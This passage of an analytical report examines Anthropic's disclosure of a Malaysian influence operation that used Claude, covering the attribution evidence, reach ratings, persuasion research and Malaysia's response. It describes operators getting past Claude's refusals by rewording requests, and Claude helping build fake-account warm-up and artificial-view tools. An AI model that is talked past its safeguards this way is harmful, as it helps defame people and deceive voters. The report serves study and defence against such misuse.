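The last part of the platform was a set of documents made to look like intelligence reports. Anthropic wrote that they contained false allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. The operators supplied the accusations, and Claude helped revise successive drafts. Anthropic did not name the politician or the organisations, which avoids repeating the smears but also prevents others from checking them.

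A dossier can do damage that mass reposting can't, because someone can send it to a journalist, an official or a party rival and say that it leaked from a security agency. The recipient may then repeat the allegation under their own name, and the public never sees the document. Anthropic did not say whether the operators sent the dossiers to anyone.

Anthropic said the allegations were "entirely made up by the actors". The only evidence it gave was that Claude's own research found nothing to corroborate them. This does not show that they were invented, because an allegation can be true without leaving any trace that an AI model could find. Anthropic may well have had better evidence that it did not publish, such as messages in which the operators asked for accusations to be invented.

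### What Claude refused

Anthropic reported that Claude several times refused all or part of a request from the operators. It recognised one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that openly referred to a psychological operation. The operators then "negotiated sanitized wording" and kept building toward the same result. Anthropic did not publish the requests or say how many Claude refused and how many it carried out.

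In another case, a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic did much the same thing. The user had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, Anthropic wrote, the user gave it a neutral name and kept the scoring. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user used claims from anonymous sources instead.

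The second refusal achieved more than the first. An accusation against a named person needs the person's name, so Claude could withhold the harmful part by declining to write it, but a scoring system works the same way whatever its columns are called. Refusing to write code for a harmful project generally has this problem, because a user can describe the program differently and still get one that does the same thing. A refusal may even help the user by showing which words to avoid.

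Many pieces of the Malaysian platform would also have looked ordinary on their own. Marketing agencies use dashboards that count likes and views, political scientists match census tables to constituencies, and many legitimate services collect and summarise news articles. A human programmer given one of these jobs by a contractor would probably do it without asking what the other contractors were building. If Claude refused all such jobs, it would turn away many honest customers to inconvenience a few dishonest ones.

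That explanation is incomplete, however, because Claude helped build a warm-up routine for fake accounts and a setting for artificial views, which both have an obvious use in deception. The defensive cover story may explain why Claude helped, since a company that detects fake accounts might have a reason to simulate them. But Anthropic did not say how the operators worded these requests or whether Claude objected to them, so it is hard to tell whether the operators hid their purpose well or Claude missed an obvious one.

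A company can also judge the account as a whole. Someone who reads a month of requests together will see the voter records, the fake accounts and the defamatory dossier, and won't need to decide whether a dashboard is suspicious on its own. Anthropic observed that influence operations increasingly run from stored files of instructions, which operators reuse almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. These files make an operation easier to expand, but they also show investigators in writing what the operators want. Reviewing whole accounts means scrutinizing everyone's work more closely, including that of parties and campaign consultants who profile constituencies lawfully.

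Anthropic eventually found the account through its internal detections, after individual refusals had failed to stop it. By then the operators had a targeting system, about a thousand accounts and a working news site. Anthropic listed code repositories, where programmers store their software, among the indicators of the operation. The operators therefore probably had their own copies of what Claude had written, and could take them to another company's model or to one they ran themselves.

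## How strong the evidence is on who ran it, who paid and whom it reached

Anthropic's evidence is strongest on what happened inside the Claude account, where its investigators could see that someone had asked for a voter-targeting system and a warm-up routine. They were much less able to learn who employed the operators, who paid them and whether any voter saw the results. Banks, email providers and X hold most of the records that would answer those questions.

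Anthropic said an AI company may catch operators while they are still choosing targets and drafting material, earlier than a social media company, which usually notices an operation once the posts are circulating. Some of the plans at that stage may never be carried out.

### The link to the Istanbul company

Anthropic said that its investigation had found "clear links" between the platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, and that the company sold access to the platform. The second claim is much stronger, because a link could be an email address, a rented server or a company name in a file, while a sale means that somebody offered the product on the company's behalf. Anthropic did not describe its evidence for either claim or say how confident it was.

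Anthropic gave readers evidence they can weigh for themselves in other cases in the same report, but nothing comparable for BBS. In the French case, it said that someone had registered the fake news sites from France within ten weeks, and that a shared technical identifier tied roughly 70 of them to one account. The Iranian users repeatedly told Claude where they worked, and some of their documents carried their institutions' branding. Anthropic also linked an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates "with high confidence", and reported that the user's file of standing instructions named senior officials as the intended recipients.

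There are still reasons to take the finding seriously. The investigators had the operators' own marketing documents, which may well have named the company. They also didn't name an organisation in every case. In Kenya, Anthropic thought one user's posts were plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but wrote that it had not identified the organisation responsible. Publicly accusing a private firm of selling election manipulation also risks a lawsuit, so Anthropic probably had more evidence than it published. The public has to take that on trust, as it did in 2022 when Meta reported links between a troll farm and the Malaysian police without describing them.

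Even a well-documented link to BBS would not prove that BBS directed the operation. If the platform's code were on a server that BBS rented, an employee following orders could have put it there, but so could an employee running a private business after hours or a former partner who had kept the password. To distinguish between these possibilities, an investigator would need to know who gave the instructions and where the money went.

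### What BBS said

On 11 September, the day after the report appeared, BBS posted a statement in Turkish on LinkedIn denying any "involvement, knowledge, or approval" regarding the activities Anthropic described, according to Malaysiakini. The company said it was conducting an internal review, which would consider whether someone, possibly a person previously associated with it, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge. It said it would file a criminal complaint with the chief public prosecutor's office once it had initial concrete findings.

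BBS therefore denied responsibility but did not rule out that the traces led to its name or equipment. Anthropic could be right about the links even if BBS's management knew nothing. The claim that BBS sold access to the platform is harder to reconcile with the denial. If Anthropic saw an invoice or contract in BBS's name, BBS would have to explain who issued it and who received the payment. A former associate could have forged such a document, but bank records would probably expose the forgery.

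The company has two owners, each with a 50% stake, according to Turkish trade registry records that Malaysiakini consulted, so an inquiry into what the company knew would start with a small number of people. It is unclear whether BBS has filed its complaint or whether Anthropic has replied to the denial.

Turkish coverage on 11 September left it unclear which company had issued a denial. According to the summary of *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması*, published by the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, the company had rejected the accusation and cited a similarity of names. The headline of 12punto's *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026) attributes the denial to "BBS Teknoloji". This may be a second company that people had mistaken for BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, or 12punto may have shortened the name, in which case one company gave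 two explanations.

Those explanations are hard to reconcile. A company that only had a similar name would have little reason to investigate whether its former associates had misused its digital assets. Malaysiakini gave the company's full name, quoted its statement and reported where and when the statement appeared, so its account is the better guide to BBS's position. The similar-name defence may have come from someone else.

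### The request for a million views

Anthropic did not name a client for any part of the platform. Its most suggestive evidence was a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, which it described as supporting him. Anthropic did not say who made the request, or whether it found the request in an instruction to Claude or in the platform's own records.

The request does not show that Anwar or his office ordered the views, because inflating the figures on a public account does not require the owner's permission. A party official, a supporter or a businessman hoping for a favour could have entered the prime minister's username in the dashboard without telling him.

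There may have been no customer. A programmer who had just built the view counter would have needed an account name and a number to test it. A salesman might have chosen the prime minister's account for a demonstration because prospective buyers would recognise it. Tal Hanan similarly used his fake accounts to promote a rumour about an emu, to convince people he thought were customers that his software worked.

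Other details make a pro-government client more plausible than the request alone does. The dossiers attacked an opposition politician, the dashboard tracked a senior government official's account, and the operators pursued a contract with a government regulator. An opposition party is very unlikely to have paid for that combination. But a vendor hoping to win government business might have prepared all of it before anyone had paid. An order from a client or a record of payment could settle the matter, but Anthropic did not say whether it had either.

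The French case shows how hard it is to infer a client from the content. Anthropic found 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), which typically supported the Congolese government. Anthropic thought the operation might reflect the interests of customers with a stake in the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda, but could not confirm who they were. Those articles made up less than 4% of the network's output, and the rest took different political sides in different countries. In Kenya, the user who produced pro-government posts also advertised retail brands with the same method. People who sell influence don't have to share their clients' politics, and the samples they produce can look like their finished work.

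Two Turkish outlets credited Anthropic with clearer statements about who ordered the operation than it made. 12punto reported that Anthropic had found no evidence that Anwar, his party or the Malaysian government had ordered it. Samanyolu Haber reported in *Türkiye bağlantılı şirketten Malezya seçimlerinde akıl almaz oyunlar* (2026) that Anthropic had stressed it could not determine who had requested the views. Neither statement appears in Anthropic's entry on Malaysia.

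The omission matters because Anthropic included such statements in other entries. It found no evidence that a government had directed the French network, no evidence of government involvement in Kenya, and no proof that the Awami League had directed or funded the fake news in Bangladesh. It did not address the question for Malaysia. That doesn't suggest Anwar was involved, but his supporters can't cite Anthropic as having cleared him.

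### The contract with the regulator

Anthropic wrote that the actor had pursued a contract with the MCMC, and that it "found no evidence that this pursuit succeeded". This is weaker than saying that the pursuit failed. The investigators could search the Claude account, but the regulator could have signed a contract that was never mentioned there.

The operators used Claude for so much of their work that a real government client would probably have left some trace there, such as a request to adapt the dashboard or draft a progress report. The absence of any such trace makes a contract somewhat less likely.

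The word "pursued" is also vague. It could mean that the operators met officials several times, or that they drafted a proposal with Claude and never sent it. Samanyolu Haber pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed which services the proposed contract covered or how far any talks had gone. If the operators never sent the proposal, Anthropic's account and the MCMC's denial could both be accurate.

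An approach might also have looked innocent to the people who received it. Samanyolu Haber reports that BBS advertises cybersecurity services for public institutions, banking, energy, aviation and telecommunications. The operators presented the platform as a defensive tool. An official could have met a company representative without learning about the fake accounts.

The MCMC can investigate much of this without Anthropic. It could search its own tenders, correspondence and appointment records for BBS. It might need Anthropic's help if the operators approached the MCMC under another company's name.

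### How far the operation spread

Anthropic measured reach with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, published through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in 2020. A "breakout" happens when an operation's material moves from the community where the operators planted it to a new one. The six categories are:

1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
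2. The material either reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without breaking out on any of them.
3. The material reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick up the material and carry it beyond social media.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people repeat the material to their own audiences.
6. The material leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

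Suppose a fake news site publishes a false story about a school, and a hundred fake accounts on X repost it. If only the fake accounts share the story, it has not broken out, however often they repost it. If real parents start sharing it on X and Facebook, it has reached Category Three. It reaches Category Four if a newspaper repeats it as fact, and Category Six if the education ministry closes the school because of the story.

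Anthropic rated the Malaysian operation Category Two, explaining that the operators had distributed their assets across multiple platforms, "but without evidence of breakout into authentic communities". This fits the second half of the definition, although the operation's presence outside X was apparently small, with Anthropic listing a news site and a YouTube channel with one video. If the operation had used only the X accounts, without breakout, it would have been Category One, so the higher rating does not mean that it reached more real people.

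The French advertising agency's network also received a Two, for the same reason. Anthropic found the content only on the network's own websites and social media accounts, and most of the articles it identified drew little observable engagement. The Kenyan posts received a One, which is consistent with the other ratings, because they stayed within a network on a single platform.

The rating of the Bangladeshi case is harder to understand. Anthropic rated it Three because videos matching the operation's output appeared on several social media channels and accounts. But it found no evidence that the material had reached an audience beyond those accounts, and it could not identify all the channels involved. A Three would make sense if other people had picked up the videos independently, but if the operator controlled the channels, the case should have been a Two, like the Malaysian one. Anthropic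 did not establish which had happened.

Anthropic also gave the Emirati operation a Three, citing activity across several social media platforms. It wrote that a higher rating would require evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy, but did not explain how the material had broken out. By that reasoning, the Malaysian operation might also have received a Three.

The Central African operation received a Four, mainly because Radio Lengo Songo broadcast its content every day on 98.9 FM. The station was not independent: the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded it, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, whose work Anthropic cited. Anthropic gave only a Two to an Iranian opposition network that used its own television and radio outlets, so owning a broadcaster was not enough for a Four. The Central African operation probably scored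 higher because local news outlets also carried its content. If those outlets were independent, the Four is reasonable.

Anthropic therefore seems to have applied the scale unevenly around Category Three, although its rating for Malaysia follows the definition. The difference in ratings is poor evidence that the Bangladeshi videos had more real viewers than the Malaysian posts.

The scale also suits some parts of the Malaysian platform better than others. It tracks how material spreads from the accounts that planted it, which works for articles on Malaysia Pulse. It works less well for artificial views on the prime minister's account, because his posts are genuine and already have a real audience. A million extra views could make him look more popular without moving any material into a new community. Dossiers are also difficult to track, because an operator could give one to an editor or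 a party official, and outsiders would see nothing until the recipient repeated the allegation in public.

The operation's reach is also uncertain. Anthropic could not verify the dashboard figures, which came from the operators' own tools. It put the number of fake accounts at "roughly a thousand" in one place and "over 1,000" in another. It did not say whether its investigators had counted accounts on X or taken the number from the operators' software. The pictures of fake profiles show that some of the accounts existed, but not how many were working.

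Anthropic produced more direct evidence of publication in the Russian state-media cases. It matched text Claude wrote to published posts, including one on Telegram with about 2,000 views, and confirmed that some of Claude's output was broadcast. It did not publish a similar match for Malaysia Pulse. Publishing even a few of the site's articles alongside Claude's drafts would have shown how closely the site followed them, and a count of real readers would have been much better evidence of its reach.

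### What outsiders could check, and what the ban left in place

Anthropic published five kinds of indicators for the Malaysian case: domains, server addresses, code repositories, fake accounts and the synthetic news channel. Other investigators can use each kind to test a different part of the story.

The account names are the easiest place for a researcher to start, by checking when each account was created, what it posted and whether the accounts promoted the same material at the same time. A domain's registration record usually gives a date, although privacy services often hide the buyer's name. Server addresses can connect sites that appear unrelated, but hosting companies sometimes put many customers on one address. The repositories may be the most useful for attribution, because they commonly record a name, an email address and a time with each change to the code. Programmers can enter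 a false name, but they may sometimes forget to.

These checks could confirm that the operation took place without showing who was responsible. A researcher might find hundreds of accounts promoting Malaysia Pulse within minutes of each other and still have no evidence that BBS was involved.

X could check much more, because it can examine the connections behind the accounts, count how many were active and look for a sudden rise in views on the prime minister's posts. Anthropic's entry on Malaysia did not cite confirmation from X or from outside researchers. In the Central African case, by contrast, All Eyes on Wagner and a related group, INPACT, provided the original tip and independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic wrote that it had shared indicators with the relevant platforms across the operations it described, so X presumably received the Malaysian ones, but Anthropic did not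 report what X did with them.

Banning the account cut off one source of text and code, but did not affect the fake accounts, Malaysia Pulse or the voter records. Operators can also use more than one company's models. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after being removed, so that person had apparently used both companies' models.

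It is also unclear how far Anthropic's ban in the Malaysian case extended. In the French, Kenyan and Central African cases, Anthropic wrote that it had removed both the account and the organisation behind the activity, but for Malaysia it mentioned only the account. This may be only a difference in wording, since Anthropic described attributing activity to an organisation as part of its normal procedure. But if it banned only the account, other people at the organisation could have continued to use Claude.

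## Whether such a platform can change votes

Anthropic rated the Malaysian operation only a Two on the Breakout Scale, having found no evidence that its material reached real communities. More skilled operators might reach more people with the same tools. But to change a vote, the material would have to reach someone who wasn't already planning to vote that way, persuade them, and keep them persuaded until polling day. Researchers have measured some of these steps well and others hardly at all. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta still treated it as an open question whether AI-assisted influence campaigns move public opinion.

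### Inflated popularity

A million artificial views on a politician's account could influence voters in two ways. Voters might see the number and conclude that other people like the politician, or X's ranking software might show the posts to more people because of the extra engagement.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) developed the first idea in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, arguing that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. A crowd of fake accounts can exploit this, because readers think they are seeing many independent judgments when one operator controls them all. The article, by 22 researchers, is an argument about what could happen, not an experiment. They wrote that the harms depend on how platforms rank posts and how well they police fake accounts.

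The article also describes more advanced technology than the Malaysian accounts seem to have used. Its "swarms" are groups of AI agents that remember their past conversations, vary what they write and adapt to the replies they get. The accounts in Anthropic's images reposted and shared the platform's content, as older botnets did.

Repetition alone may still have some effect. People tend to rate a claim as truer after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how campaigns exploit this by posting one message from many accounts, and raises the concern that AI could strengthen the tactic. The effect is more relevant to a thousand accounts repeating an accusation than to a view counter, which doesn't repeat any claim.

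The best evidence from a real election comes from an older study, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The researchers surveyed 1,496 American users of Twitter (now X) several times during the 2016 presidential campaign and matched their answers to the posts that had appeared in their timelines. Although 70% of respondents had been exposed to at least one post from a foreign influence account, 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of all exposures to posts from Russian accounts. Self-described strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the Russian campaign to help Donald Trump mostly reached people who already supported him.

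Other political posts also far outnumbered the Russian ones. In the last month of the campaign, respondents got about four Russian posts a day on average, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

This was an observational study, and a survey of that size could miss a very small effect. Schroeder and colleagues add that the Russian operation depended on human labour, which limited how quickly it could adapt, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. But the Russian accounts got most of their exposure from ordinary users who retweeted them, an advantage the Malaysian accounts apparently lacked. An artificial view on the prime minister's post shows voters nothing new unless it leads X's software to show the post to more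 people. None of these works tested whether a higher view count wins votes.

Many operations still fail to spread. In June 2026 OpenAI described an operation of Chinese origin that tried to exploit American concerns about data centres. OpenAI found no evidence that the operation had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

### Tailored messages

AI can change opinions when people agree to talk to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average,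 and the average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points.

Some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead of having a conversation. The conversations moved opinions more than the message did, by 2.94 points (41%) in one comparison and 3.60 points (52%) in another. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinions by about seven points. A post on X is more like the message than a conversation, although paid participants read far more attentively than people scrolling through X.

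Tailoring messages to each participant added very little. In some conditions the models were told what a participant thought about the issue and why, and some models had also been trained on data that included people's age, gender and party. Personalisation increased the effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, in two American studies of controversial issues, that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, although Hackenburg's team did.

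These results suggest that tailoring messages to voter profiles adds little persuasive power. The models in the British experiments had more information about each person than a constituency profile contains, and using it added less than a point. But the experiments tested whether tailoring improves an argument on a subject that the researchers had already chosen. An operator could use the profiles to choose the subject, such as university quotas in one seat and a sultan's dignity in another. Neither study tested this, and it could matter much more than the wording, especially in a country where race and religion already divide the parties.

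Opinions on an issue are also easier to move than votes. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans each exchange three rounds of messages with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model tailored its arguments to each participant's stated preferences. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the favoured candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale. The effect was strongest on people who initially opposed the candidate, and conversations about policy worked better than those about personality. Lin's team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where voters probably had weaker loyalties, the effect was more than ten points.

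About a third of the effect on candidate support remained a month later. In the British study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to one model remained after a month. An operator who persuades people in June therefore loses more than half of the gain by July, unless the messages continue.

The participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out. A fake account conceals the attempt to persuade, which could make people less guarded. But they aren't paid to keep reading. Hackenburg and colleagues considered this perhaps the most important limit on their findings, because long, fact-filled conversations were the most persuasive and few people may want to have them outside a survey.

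The models' ability to argue is unlikely to hold an operation back. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a paper from June 2026, compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them former world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts. An operator also doesn't need one of the best models. A customer banned by Anthropic could do what Hackenburg and colleagues did with a small model whose weights are public. They added a second program that picked the most persuasive of at least a dozen candidate replies, which raised the model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model.

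The Malaysian platform doesn't seem to have used this strength, since Anthropic reported no conversations between its accounts and voters.

### False news and smears

Malaysia Pulse closely resembles DC Weekly, a well-studied fake American news site with ties to Russia. DC Weekly published other outlets' articles under the names of fictional journalists, copying them almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when it began using AI to rewrite them. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected 22,889 of its articles from before and after the change.

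The site's daily output grew to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers measured this against a busy period before the change, because the site had slowed in the two months just before it. AI also let the operators use a wider range of sources, since a model could translate a Russian article or give a mainstream one the slant they wanted. The team then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published in each period. Readers of both sets agreed with the articles' main claims substantially more than people who hadn't read them. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

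Wack's team cited an earlier experiment with a similar result, which concluded that AI-written versions of covert propaganda articles were about as persuasive as the originals. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, the experiment tested both on 8,221 Americans, using six articles that likely came from state-aligned Russian or Iranian campaigns.

AI therefore made this kind of propaganda cheaper to produce without making it noticeably better. The survey participants were also required to read the articles, whereas Malaysia Pulse's operators had to attract readers, and there is no public count of how many they attracted. Most of DC Weekly's articles were background for a few invented stories. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts. A site with few regular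 readers can still do damage if one of its stories reaches somebody prominent.

Lying does not seem to make an argument more persuasive in itself. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. But a smear may depend on a lie, because it has to accuse a particular person of something, and that person may have done nothing wrong.

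OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, provides the strongest recent evidence that such material can spread. It describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, under a fictitious director named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

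One recording purported to show Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another, which appeared in May during protests against Bolivia's government, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reported that the Bolivian government issued a denial. OpenAI rated the campaign a five on a six-point impact scale, where most operations it tracks get a one or a two. It gave a four to an Iranian operation whose seven invented journalists had placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

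These cases show that AI-assisted operations can reach people beyond their own fake accounts. But a denial shows only that officials thought a rumour worth answering, and nobody measured whether the rumour changed any votes. The Russian campaign also relied on much more than AI. It recruited local researchers, who produced much of the think tank's material and apparently didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

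The false dossiers in the Malaysian case resemble the fake leaked documents, and they are probably the part of the platform that could do the most damage with the least reach. The Bolivian recording worked because it gave protesters a specific reason for alarm at a tense moment. An accusation against a Malaysian politician in the last days of a campaign could work the same way if someone with a real audience repeated it, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

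### What it would take to reverse one seat

Malaysia has some very close seats, where a small effect would be enough. In the official results of the 2022 general election, BN's chairman, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, won Bagan Datuk in the state of Perak with 16,578 votes. The PH candidate came second with 16,230, so the majority was 348. (Nothing connects the alleged platform to this seat.)

Each voter who switches from the winner to the runner-up reduces the majority by two. If 174 people had switched, the two candidates would have tied, and 175 would have reversed the result. The number of voters an operation must reach is 175 divided by the share of them who switch, which is 17,500 if 1% do.

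The table gives the number of voters an operation would have to reach in this seat, and in two imaginary seats with larger majorities.

| Majority | Switchers needed | Reach needed at 0.5% | At 1% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 348 (Bagan Datuk) | 175 | 35,000 | 17,500 | 5,834 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 100,200 | 50,100 | 16,700 |
| 3,000 | 1,501 | 300,200 | 150,100 | 50,034 |

The lower rates are more realistic. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The 3% column is generous because it counts every point of support in the upper result of Lin's American experiment as a vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will still vote for somebody else.

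The two leading candidates in Bagan Datuk received 32,808 votes between them. If the operation converted 1% of the people it reached, it would have to reach more than half that number. At 0.5%, it would have to reach more than the full number. If 3% changed their minds a month before the election but only a third of them stuck with it, the rate on polling day would be 1%, and the operation would have to reach three times as many people as it would if they all had. Persuading the winner's supporters to stay at home is less efficient than converting them, because each abstention reduces the majority by one vote instead of two.

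Reaching the right 17,500 people would also be hard with public posts on X. If an operation reached voters at random across 222 seats of equal size, it would need to reach about 3.9 million of them to get 17,500 in one seat. However, a national campaign would work on every close seat at once. If it moved 1% of all voters from a rival to its client, the client would gain every seat where it had finished second to that rival by less than two percentage points. That would be a remarkable result for any campaign, and a thousand accounts that apparently never reached real communities could not have come close to it.

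### Harm without changed votes

An operation can harm people without affecting an election. A false dossier could lead a party to deny a politician a nomination, or a donor to stop funding a civil-society group, however few ordinary voters the operation persuades.

Misusing voter records is also harmful even if the targeting fails. If the operators obtained names and addresses without permission, those voters lost control of their information when someone copied it.

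Schroeder and colleagues describe two further dangers. Coordinated fake accounts could harass politicians, journalists and dissidents until they withdrew from public life, before anyone realized the anger was artificial. Once people know that many accounts are fake, they may also stop trusting the real ones. Doubts about an election commission would be especially damaging, because losing candidates and their supporters need a reason to accept the count.

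Publicity about an operation can feed the same distrust. According to the same article, some operators may welcome exposure because it can cause as much confusion as a successful deception, and people can discredit a genuine user by calling them a bot. A Malaysian who sincerely supports Anwar can't easily prove that her account isn't one of the thousand. Exaggeration also helps sellers like Tal Hanan, who want clients to believe that they can swing elections.

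That is a good reason to publish an operation's known reach along with its methods, as Anthropic did with its rating, but a weaker reason to withhold news of the operation. The politician and organisations named in the dossiers can answer the accusations only if they know about them, and voters can ask where their records went only if someone tells them the records may have been taken.

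## How Malaysia responded, September to December 2026

The MCMC responded about a day after Anthropic's report appeared, denying any part in the operation and promising to find out more. In November the government told Parliament that the commission was still waiting for information. Neither side seems to have published the request to Anthropic or said when the MCMC sent it.

### The denial of 11 September

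CNA reported Anthropic's allegations, including the claim about a contract with the MCMC, early in the afternoon of Friday 11 September, Malaysian time. Malaysian news sites had published the commission's response by about nine that evening. The MCMC was taking the report seriously and examining the issues it raised, according to The Star's *MCMC takes Anthropic report seriously, reviewing issues raised* (2026).

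The commission also set out a plan, which Haizan quoted at length. It would seek information and further explanation from "pihak-pihak berkaitan" (the relevant parties) to establish the facts and context. It would then decide what to do within its jurisdiction, based on the evidence, and might work with other authorities. The commission did not name Anthropic, the obvious party to ask, and the phrase could also have covered BBS, the Istanbul company, and X.

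The MCMC therefore ruled out its own involvement while it was still finding out what had happened. An organisation can sometimes do that honestly within a day by searching its contracts and payments for a company's name, but the MCMC did not say it had searched them.

The commission also did not say whether anyone connected with the platform had ever approached it, which was closer to what Anthropic had alleged. Utusan Malaysia's *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik* (2026) summarised the denial as covering any activity to influence political sentiment, "as alleged" in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had written that the operators wanted the commission's business, but had not accused the commission of taking part in such activity.

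The commission also argued that the matters in the report fell outside its mandate. This too is largely inconclusive, because public bodies sometimes exceed their mandates. In the same statement, the MCMC described protecting the public and tackling online harm as central to its responsibilities, and under their cover story the operators offered help with that work.

### The first calls for an investigation

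Neow Choo Seong also issued a statement on 11 September, which newspapers published the next day. He is both information chief of the MCA's youth wing and communications director of BN, so the warnings attributed to the two organisations came from one man.

Neow called the alleged operation "a direct threat to Malaysia's electoral integrity", according to The Straits Times. He asked what the government was doing to detect such operations, why a private technology company had found this one before the Malaysian authorities did, and how anyone could be sure no others were running undetected. He said the government could not keep responding only after outsiders exposed an operation, and wanted the MCMC and Communications Minister Fahmi to explain how well prepared the country was.

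"Direct threat" is a strong description of an operation that, by Anthropic's account, never reached real communities. His worry about undetected operations is more persuasive, because a low rating for one platform doesn't indicate how many others exist.

Part of the answer to his question about the private company is that Anthropic could read what the operators asked Claude to build, and no Malaysian agency could. But the fake accounts and Malaysia Pulse were public. In 2022, researchers at an American university who had no access to Meta's internal data noticed part of the network that Meta later linked to the Malaysian police. A Malaysian agency could have noticed this operation in the same way, although people have little reason to report one with few real readers.

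Neow made three demands:

- a joint investigation by the MCMC, the police and CyberSecurity Malaysia, the government's technical agency for computer security, to identify the network's domestic or foreign backers
- comprehensive legislation and enforcement against the misuse of generative AI for deepfakes, coordinated disinformation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support)
- a public explanation of the existing safeguards against manipulation of elections by states and companies

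A joint investigation would have helped, since police can pursue criminal suspects and have established ways of contacting police abroad. But it would not have solved the problem of independence, because the MCMC would have been investigating a case that mentioned it, alongside a police force that Meta had linked to a troll farm four years earlier.

On 12 September Azalina Othman Said, a minister in Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's department and UMNO's information chief, called for a thorough and impartial investigation. She said the key questions were who was behind the operation, who financed it and whose interests it served, according to Malaysiakini's *Azalina urges fair probe after Anthropic exposes Malaysia influence operation* (2026).

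Asking whose interests the operation served is awkward for the government because one of the few details Anthropic gave was a request for a million views in support of the prime minister. Azalina did not accuse him of anything. She has also cautioned more generally against using AI to manipulate perceptions, and a Straits Times headline quoted her advice that "many comments don't mean many people".

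Both politicians had partisan reasons to press the matter, because BN was fighting Anwar's alliance in state elections. Neow addressed "the Government" as if his coalition were outside it. Their questions were still reasonable, and because one came from inside the cabinet, they are harder to dismiss as opposition propaganda.

On 16 September, *Siasat segera siapa biayai operasi politik AI* (Abd. Halim, 2026) reported another call for the government to find out who had financed and directed the operation, this time as a matter of foreign interference.

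The Election Commission and Bersih, a coalition of civil-society groups that campaigns for clean elections, do not seem to have been prominent in the debate. The commission could have contributed useful information, because it sells the electoral roll and should know who has bought it.

### Parliament hears about the request

On 4 November Fahmi said the MCMC was seeking further information and clarification from Anthropic, The Star reported. This was nearly eight weeks after the commission promised to approach the relevant parties. He now named the company but otherwise described the same inquiry.

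The government responded again on 11 November and apparently repeated most of that response to MPs later in the month. According to Morden, Wan Saiful Wan Jan, an opposition MP from PN, complained on 23 November that he was getting an identical answer.

The ministry's written reply to Parliament on 17 November attracted much more attention abroad. It answered a question from Ronald Kiandee, an opposition MP, according to *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA* (Vila Camino, 2026). The ministry wrote that the MCMC was collecting details from Anthropic to clarify who was behind the operation and who might be responsible.

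International news agencies picked up the reply of 17 November, which reported that the MCMC was still seeking an explanation from Anthropic. The MCMC had announced more than two months earlier that it intended to seek one, but readers in Denmark and Spain could easily have thought that the request was new. On 18 November, the Danish fact-checking site Tjekdet ran a report from the French agency AFP under a headline saying that the government was "now" demanding answers. A Spanish newspaper reported, from the agency EFE, that Malaysia was asking Anthropic for explanations.

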